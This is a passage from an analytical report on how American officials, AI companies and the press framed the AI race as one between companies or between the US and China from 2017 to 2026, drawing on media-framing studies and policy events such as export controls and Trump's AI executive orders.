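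In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. They mention China more than 30 times, at least once in every policy proposal, according to the publication Transformer. OpenAI used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government, and the right to train models on copyrighted work. It argued that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and American ones could not.

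The next attempt came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down, and the head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Amodei, who was among the people in the industry most worried about China, opposed the ban in the New York Times and asked for a federal transparency law. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Many senators who wanted to beat China evidently didn't think this required blocking state laws. Trump revived the idea in a December order on overriding state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) treats as a forerunner of his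 2026 policy.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. The plan opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, more AI in government and especially in the Pentagon, and pressure on states not to regulate. It also called for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications to friendly countries.

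### Two meanings of winning

These exports reflected a new idea of what winning meant. Aschenbrenner and the commission thought the United States would win by reaching AGI first, but several of Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This is a contest for market share, much like the one between Microsoft and Google in 2023, but with all the American companies on the same side.

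The two ideas lead to opposite conclusions about selling chips to China. If the race ends at AGI, every advanced chip sold to a Chinese lab shortens the American lead. If the race is over whose technology the world uses, refusing a sale sends a customer to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and gives China a reason to improve its own chips. Sacks made the second argument, and Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

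Anthropic took the first view, and the disagreement became public in the spring of 2025. When Anthropic called for stricter enforcement and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling tall tales. Both companies said they wanted America to win, but they disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive and how quickly Chinese factories could replace the restricted chips. Anthropic had the better case if AGI would arrive before Huawei caught up, and Nvidia did if it would arrive after.

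The administration never quite chose between promoting exports and restricting them. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weakened chip made for that market, and in July it reversed the decision. The Action Plan recommended tighter enforcement of the chip controls alongside the export drive. Sales of a stronger chip, the H200, were still at an impasse in May 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

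### The race in 2026

By then AI's skill at finding software flaws had revived the case for testing. Anthropic was withholding a model called Mythos from the public because it could expose weaknesses in the systems of banks and hospitals, and the White House drafted an order giving the government up to 90 days' access to such models before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before it was due. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Sacks, who had left his post, had reportedly telephoned that morning to warn that the review could become compulsory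 and help China. Some reports also credited calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but Musk and Meta said that the two men had spoken to Trump only after he had decided. OpenAI supported the order, a source told Semafor. On 2 June Trump signed a version that asks companies for up to 30 days' access before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

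A week before the cancelled ceremony, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start official talks on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed (The Standard, 2026). The two governments had not formally discussed the risks of AI since 2024, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would cover ways to keep the most powerful models from criminals and other non-state actors. He thought China was interested because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). His view is close to Aschenbrenner's advice to negotiate from a lead. As of July, the first meeting was planned for September (Washington Examiner, 2026).

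*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google favoured a coordinated slowdown that September. Congress was divided and had not acted. The companies were now asking for something close to the demand made of them in the 2023 pause letter. Trump refused for much the same reason Schmidt had given then, that the United States was competing with China.

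## How far did the framing change, and what explains it?

A few famous statements can show that a framing existed, but not how common it was. The best counts of race language in the press come from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security. Those counts stop in 2020, more than two years before the pause letter.

### Counting race language up to 2020

CSET's first study, *Mainframes*, covered more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Foreign Affairs and the military news site Defense One published between 2012 and 2019. The researchers recorded how writers used the "competition frame", which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. Most used it to explain the state of the world, though a growing share called for change or criticised the frame itself. The Americans who most often used the frame to call for change came from the technology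 industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Outside the United States, people in the French and Russian governments used it this way most often.

In a much larger follow-up, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI. They compared the competition frame with three others, which present AI as a threat to jobs, a source of enormous wealth, or a step towards killer robots.

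| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but it appeared in only about one in 75 AI articles. More than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four, and many of those were plain financial reporting. The competition frame's share peaked in 2015, two years before Putin spoke and China published its plan, then fell and levelled off. The number of articles using it kept growing because journalists were writing far more about AI. Imbrie and colleagues link the 2015 peak in the killer-robots frame to a campaign against autonomous weapons. That campaign may also have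 raised the competition figure, since that year's open letter warned of an arms race in such weapons.

These figures probably understate how often people spoke of a race, because an article counted only if it contained a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "superiority" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. Putin's sentence about the ruler of the world, for example, contains none of the researchers' terms.

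AI companies made up 35.9 percent of the organisations mentioned in the competition articles, US government bodies 16.7 percent and foreign governments 1.4 percent. Google was mentioned most often. These figures may understate how often the press described a race between nations, because a journalist can write about a race with China without naming a Chinese ministry. Xi Jinping and Putin were among the politicians who appeared most often across the four frames. Three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) also supplied about 30 percent of the competition cases, and a company that pays for a press release will name itself in it.

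The bigger problem is that the definition of a race covers both governments and companies, so the total includes articles about Google and Facebook competing for researchers as well as articles about an arms race with China. The counts are good evidence that race language was neither new in 2017 nor very common, but they don't distinguish races between governments from races between companies.

### After 2020

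No published count seems to separate races between states from races between companies for 2021 to 2025, when the framing is supposed to have changed twice. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, compared coverage in the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, but they were studying the contest between the United States and China, so they had already chosen states as the racers. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a report by the media-monitoring firm Carma on 12,000 articles from 2025, found that OpenAI received 22 percent of all coverage of AI companies. ChatGPT appeared in 36 percent of the articles and DeepSeek in 19 percent. Companies were plainly still in the news in 2025, the year of the AI Action Plan, but an article about DeepSeek could describe a race between companies or between states.

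Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed far more text for *Method, Mind, and Morality*: 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and almost 1.4 million tweets from 2018 to April 2023. They used software that groups words with related meanings into topics. The topics they present include "China Rising", "Companies" and "OpenAI", but none is about a race. They also interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and concluded that people mainly disagreed about how to build AI, whether it resembles a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. One data scientist, whom they call Deepak, compared AI to Britain's takeover of the Indian textile trade and worried about "few companies or few countries gaining power".

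Closer readings of smaller samples suggest that the national framing was common even while the company framing was at its height. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a belief that senators and company representatives often expressed. For example, Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, cautioned the senators against adopting China's regulations.

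Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, suggests why the two framings mix so easily. He examined 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Company speakers repeatedly used the metaphor of a race, which requires opponents but lets the speaker leave them unnamed. Dario Amodei told senators that companies were racing to be first and that "others who are not likely to slow down anytime soon" were driving progress. A listener could take the others to be OpenAI or China. Campaigners preferred metaphors of war but did not name a credible enemy either, and Stone found that members of the public assumed it was a foreign state. Once the public had a foreign enemy in mind, the companies' talk of a champion who must win sounded like the answer.

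Stone was speaking to campaigners who wanted to win the argument, and he gave few numbers. He also took the companies' consistency as a sign of strategy, although people who sincerely agree would sound consistent too.

Governments' strategy papers combine companies and countries in another way, by describing governments as steering networks of companies, ministries and universities. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the AI arms race"), draw on an analysis of 34 such papers from China, the United States and the EU. The papers mention AI weapons only occasionally and mostly present AI as a key technology for the economy and society. In an arms race, by contrast, states act as single units. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter therefore prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", in which states want wealth and status as well as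 security and sometimes gain by cooperating.

In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) also studied government documents. They expect the race between the United States and China to intensify and the EU to be more of a bystander.

The national framing never went away. In 2023 the company framing became prominent alongside it, especially among people worried about safety. In 2024 some people who had been talking about the labs, or running them, began to talk about China.

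### Why the racers changed

One possible explanation is that people name whoever seems closest to winning, so the framing follows the technology. This fits well with 2023, when OpenAI, Microsoft and Google released products that anyone could compare, and with January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 nearly matched an American model. But it doesn't explain 2024 well, because Aschenbrenner, Altman and the congressional commission all described a race with China before R1 came out, and Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models were second-tier at best. R1 didn't determine the framing either, since Americans could have treated DeepSeek as one more rival for OpenAI.

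Companies had good reasons to prefer describing the AI race as one between nations. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry used the race with China to pursue export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's article for Transformer contains much of the evidence. The data company Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022. Alexandr Wang, then its head, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, which raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

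If this explanation is right, companies should have talked about China most when they wanted something from the government, and they often did. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google describing a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". But companies wanted contracts and light regulation in 2023 as well, so their interests alone don't explain the timing. A change in what they stood to lose might help explain it, since the pause letter was only a request, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed legal duties on them.

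The companies also wanted different policies. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia and a trade body representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted them. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology businesses had earned all they could from the controls and were looking for markets abroad. Talk of a race with China was useful to all of these companies, so their interests can explain why it spread but not which policy it would support.

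The slogan could also hurt the companies. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic research group, points out that linking AI to national security encourages the government to review and even license American companies' work. A company that only wanted to avoid government oversight would take a risk by calling its product decisive for national power.

Some people also believed what they were saying, as Liu acknowledges. The article describes how Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded both CSET and the think tank RAND, which appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Open Philanthropy (also Transformer's main funder) had given OpenAI a $30 million grant and had close links with Anthropic, but it was not selling AI to the Pentagon. Belief in the race did not always serve a company's short-term interests, either. Anthropic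 warned about China but still gave SB 1047 cautious support.

Heeks and He give officials the main role. They find that the securitisation of AI largely drives the cold-war narrative, because state actors and policy pundits see AI, which has both civilian and military uses, as key to national security and ideological competition. If they are right, officials would treat China as a threat regardless of which chatbot is popular, and policy in the Biden years is consistent with this. The chip controls came before ChatGPT and remained after the excitement about it faded. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer.

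Securitisation explains the second Trump administration less well. A government that saw Chinese AI mainly as a military threat would have had little reason to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Vance warned in Paris of foreign adversaries weaponising AI. But securitisation usually justifies more state control, and Vance was arguing for less. His speech makes more sense if people with other goals, including the companies, had come to find the language of security useful. Heeks and He review critics who similarly argue that the cold-war narrative exaggerates China's abilities and promotes commercial interests.

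These explanations largely complement each other. Officials kept using the national framing throughout, ChatGPT brought the company framing to prominence, and the threat of regulation gave companies a reason to invoke China. In the articles from 2012 to 2019 that CSET studied, people from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon were already using the same language to call for change.

### Was China racing to AGI?

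All of this concerns what Americans said about China. Whether they were right depends on what China was doing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned in 2018 that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling, thinks they were mostly wrong. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the existing AGI race is between companies, most of them based in the United States. He considers it plausible that AI could one day give a leader a decisive strategic advantage, allowing it to keep its lead indefinitely. But he thinks the claim that the United States and China are already racing for that advantage is a fiction, and a dangerous one because believing it could make it true.

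China's policy after 2017 mostly supports him. Liu's article describes the AI+ Initiative as the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI and notes that it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it aims to get industries to use the technology, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious, and the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, whereas Aschenbrenner compared it to the atomic bomb.

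Official documents may leave out what a government most wants to hide, so what China has built is better evidence. An AGI programme of the kind Americans imagined would need enormous computing power in one place, which would be harder to hide than a sentence in a plan. Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power.

In the private sector, however, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg headline that Amadori and colleagues cite. Liu counters that these companies invest only a fraction of what Western labs do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, and Alibaba would be a fairer comparison because it can pay for research out of its other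 businesses. Low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of interest, as it did for DeepSeek's founder. Some Chinese scientists do have a different goal, though. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks it needs a body that can act in the physical world.

Chinese as well as American companies are racing to AGI, but there is little sign that the Chinese government has made AGI a national goal. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they worry that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

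Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and argue that the "race" with China isn't a race. That is hard to reconcile with the two governments' other actions. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes China's rise in AI to a broad national effort, including state-backed industrial policy, strong companies and a large scientific workforce. Chinese strategy papers link civilian and military research, and some mention AI weapons such as "killer bees", according to Schmid and colleagues. In October 2026 China also proposed its own export controls on AI technology. All of this is competition between states, but it doesn't amount to a race for superintelligence, because a government can want drones, productive factories and protection for its industry without believing in AGI.

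Both races can therefore be real. A group of mostly American companies is competing to build AGI, while the American and Chinese governments compete over chips, military uses, markets and prestige. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Transformer that Chinese developers were "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and adoption. That focus is close to David Sacks's idea of winning, in which the world runs on American technology. People confuse the two races when they take evidence of one as proof of the other, for instance by treating a Chinese plan to put AI in factories as a bid for superintelligence.

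American leaders have continued to speak as if there were one race and one prize. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump declared in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is essentially the claim Putin made in 2017. People in China listen to such statements. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.
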